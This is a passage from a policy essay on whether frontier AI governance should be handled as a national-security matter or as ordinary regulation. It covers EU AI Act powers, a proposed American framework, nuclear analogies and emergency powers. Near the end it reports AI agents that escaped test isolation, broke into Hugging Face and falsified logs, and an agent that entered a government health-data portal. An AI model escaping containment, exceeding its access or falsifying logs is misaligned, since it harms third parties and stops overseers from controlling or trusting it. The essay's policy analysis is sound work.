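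A race for customers is less frightening than a race for permanent military superiority, since a company that loses a sale this year can win it back next year. It also gives officials a commercial reason to avoid sudden emergency measures, because foreign buyers want to know that their service will continue. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. An American government that cared most about adoption would have hesitated before cutting foreigners off from Fable 5.

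The administration has not consistently acted on its own definition. The Straits Times attributes the November chip rules to divisions among administration officials, some of whom apparently want to sell to China while others want to hold China back. Clayton's warning about the risk of not being first also reflects the older idea of the race.

Officials can securitize market share too. Max describes how American officials have tried to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, with uncertain success because European firms have profited from that trade. Chatham House expects Washington and Beijing to defend the market positions of their national champions. AI labs can remain strategic assets because of their exports, as oil companies have, so redefining victory lowers the stakes without making the labs ordinary businesses.

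### Published powers in Europe

The European Union has shown that a government can claim deep access to AI models without declaring an emergency. Article 91 of its AI Act lets officials demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and Article 92 lets them evaluate a model themselves or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that thinks officials have exceeded these powers can cite the text and challenge them in court. RUSI sees this as the central difference from the American order, whose threshold outsiders cannot see.

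Powers written into law do not guarantee that labs will cooperate. RUSI found that labs are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company may show more to an agency that cannot fine it, and defenders of open law should acknowledge this advantage of the American approach.

The comparison is also uneven. Most of the leading labs are American, so the EU risked less of its own industry by regulating them. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it avoids the hardest questions in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Europe has also begun to speak about its own strategic assets. In 2026 the European Commission announced a "technological sovereignty" package that includes support for the infrastructure behind frontier AI. If a European company took the lead, its government might find secrecy more attractive.

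### An American proposal with nuclear models

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an American proposal, would give the United States published rules as well. Its prospects are hard to judge because the text does not include a sponsor's name, and a plan from a committee chair would have a better chance than one from a campaign group.

It has three parts:

- A hazard scale: civilian standards officials, national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The agencies would publish them within six months.
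- Resident examiners: federal staff would work inside the leading labs, with full access to models and facilities, and check whether the safeguards match the risk. They would concern themselves only with national security and leave business decisions and content moderation alone.
- Liability for defence AI: developers would have to test and document high-risk military systems before the armed forces used them. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk, or recklessly ignored warning signs, could have to pay for the resulting harm.

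The proposal uses the language of security, comparing AI to nuclear material and deadly pathogens, but it relies on ordinary legal tools: a public standard, inspectors and civil penalties. Its closest models are the hazard categories for American nuclear facilities, the safety levels for biology laboratories, and the examiners who work inside large banks. People accept all three as routine regulation, although the dangers are severe.

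Several writers doubt that nuclear controls suit AI. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, argues that nuclear material is much easier to track than the components of AI. Another difference is that states built nuclear weapons and kept them under tight control, whereas private companies build AI and sell it to almost every industry. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who point out that nothing in the nuclear world is equivalent to releasing a powerful capability for the public to use and improve.

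These objections count more against treaties and inspections modeled on nuclear arms control than against the November proposal, which mostly borrows from workplace regulation. They do expose a weakness in the proposal's hazard scale. An American nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. But the same AI model may pose very different risks depending on the user's skill and tools. The scale would need regular revision after release, and the agencies would have to state which kinds of user and equipment they had assumed.

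The proposal also does not specify whether an examiner who finds inadequate safeguards could stop a release, or how a company could respond. If a statute settled those questions, gave companies a right of appeal and limited the length of any suspension, it would replace much of what officials now do by letter. If it left those questions to the intelligence agencies, the examiners could become another channel for officials to pressure companies in private.

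### Managing risk without naming an enemy

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend managing AI as a set of risks instead of organizing policy around threats and an enemy. They hope governments could eventually treat AI like any other policy issue. The approach would require officials to manage risks openly, use common standards and update the rules as the technology changes. Governments would also have to trust one another more, so it would be easier to begin at home than internationally.

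They cite the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order as an example of a rule that needs no securitization. Drug companies and aircraft manufacturers routinely file similar reports. The comparison is persuasive about the content of the rule but less so about its legal basis, the Defense Production Act. Congress could impose the same duty through an ordinary law.

It seems too strong to claim that registering, monitoring and controlling every AI system above a certain level of capability would probably require securitization first. Governments register every airliner and license every nuclear power station without claiming each time that the nation's survival is at stake. Registration would become an extraordinary measure if officials could use it to seize a model or stop research without giving reasons.

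Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that risk management can create a constant, vague sense of insecurity and encourage people to police themselves. Trump's June order shows a more immediate problem. It is precautionary and mostly concerns flaws that a test might find, yet its central criterion is secret. To return a policy to public debate, officials have to publish its rules and give people a way to contest them, as well as stop framing it around an enemy.

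### Guarding the weights and arguing about the rest

The most promising route is partial desecuritization, in which a government keeps special protection for some decisions and returns the others to ordinary politics. Max's central argument, that only some uses of AI become securitized, supports this route. He expects securitization to become easier as models approach decisive military capabilities, governments move work into classified programmes, and rivalry makes the public receptive.

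He describes commercial and state AI as systems with different designs and purposes. That distinction is too neat for today's labs, which may sell an army much the same model that they sell to a hospital. A government therefore cannot simply separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but it can divide the decisions about a single model, for example as follows.

| Decision | Who would make it | What could stay secret |
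|---|---|---|
| How to protect the weights | The developer and security agencies, under a statute | Details of the defences and of foreign spying |
| Who may use or examine the model | A civilian agency, by published criteria, with appeal to a court | Some evidence about individual users |
| Whether the model is safe enough to release | A civilian agency, by a published hazard scale | The test questions |
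| Who pays for harm | Courts | Evidence that a judge agrees to protect |

Model weights deserve different treatment from disputes over access or payment because nobody can recall stolen copies and foreign intelligence services are opponents with their own plans. Those disputes involve no such opponent, and a court can correct a mistake.

Suppose a researcher discovers that people can trick a widely used model into helping them break into hospital computers. The developer would have to report the flaw to the civilian agency, which would rate it on the published scale. If the rating were high enough, the agency could order the developer to switch off the affected function for everyone for two weeks. The developer could ask a judge to review the order within days, in a closed hearing if necessary. A hospital that had suffered damage could sue. The weights would stay under guard throughout, and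 nobody would need to ask whether the developer was loyal to the country.

Some steps toward desecuritizing frontier AI already have support. OpenAI's June proposal would have had CAISI test models, and Ball approved because CAISI is a civilian agency that could do most of its work unclassified. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how labs develop and release models. If so, governments could enforce such limits through ordinary inspections.

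The hardest part would be limiting how much is protected. An agency that guards weights might claim that test results are also sensitive, then that testers need clearances, until hardly any outsiders could examine a model. RUSI expects evaluators to need deeper access as models become more sophisticated, which would make the problem worse. It proposes applying established computer security principles, including minimal and time-limited access. Officials would have to follow these principles too. RUSI asks, for example, whether the government needs its full thirty-day preview to review a model or simply managed to negotiate that period.

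Passing the necessary laws would also be difficult while Trump opposes binding rules. The annual defence bill might be the easiest way to pass them, since Wiblin includes it among the bills where the parties make deals. But rules on hospitals' access to AI would then be part of a defence bill, and defence committees might want to keep control of them. Congress could avoid this by naming a civilian agency in the text.

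### Is reversal impossible?

Some sceptics believe that states never give back control over a technology that could decide a war. Max provides part of their argument, although he does not go that far. Once a government treats AI as a contest for survival, it adopts secrecy and prepares for an arms race. Its rivals do the same, which seems to prove the government right. Each round makes it harder for a politician to propose relaxing the controls without appearing naive.

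Nuclear power is a useful test case because few technologies began in deeper secrecy. Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly in 1946, then allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence in 1954. Weapons designs stayed secret, but people could challenge power stations in public hearings and courts. This happened at the height of the Cold War, so desecuritization did not require the rivalry to end first. The precedent is imperfect because a power station and a bomb are separate objects, while one AI model can do both civilian and military work. Desecuritizing AI would therefore mean separating the decisions that need secrecy from those that can be debated publicly, even when both concern the same model.

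American officials restored access to Fable 5 within three weeks. This shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it will last, because officials acted at their own discretion rather than under a public procedure.

The sceptics are probably right about some military systems. They might also prove right about the labs as a whole if one company built a model that could reliably defeat another country's defences and no competitor could match it, because governments would then have much more to lose by sharing control. But several companies now have models of similar strength, and the security measures have been intermittent and inconsistent, so it is too early to call the change permanent.

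### Would reversal be reckless?

Other critics accept that reversal is possible but think it would be dangerous. They can point to July 2026, when nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to cover their tracks. Australia has since reported that one of OpenAI's agents got into a government portal for health data. OpenAI argues that AI currently gives defenders an advantage in cybersecurity that may not last, so there is little time to fix old weaknesses. A slow debate in Congress could use up that time.

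These incidents justify urgent action, but they are weak evidence for secrecy or for measures against a foreign enemy. According to OpenAI, its models were running in an internal test with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. No spy stole them and no rival government directed them, so an export ban or a citizenship check would not have contained them. Better isolation, monitoring and incident response might have, and OpenAI asks governments to require stronger standards by law. Its request is partly self-interested, since it sells AI to defenders, but its interest here seems to match the public's.

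Ordinary law can also work quickly if legislators prepare it in advance. In March 2019 American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, using powers that Congress had already given them. Everyone knew which agency was responsible, and Boeing had to satisfy published requirements before the aircraft could carry passengers again. AI has no comparable system. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, the 2026 incidents probably will not create lasting pressure for one, because they were remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale harm. Wiblin therefore wants specialists to draft legislation before the next shock, when many more legislators will be involved and fewer of them will know the subject.

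The critics' case is stronger when a danger develops within hours, or when officials cannot describe it publicly without helping an attacker. A government would need emergency powers to respond, and might have to use them before a judge could review the evidence. Congress could still decide beforehand who may use these powers, for how long, and when the government must explain its actions.
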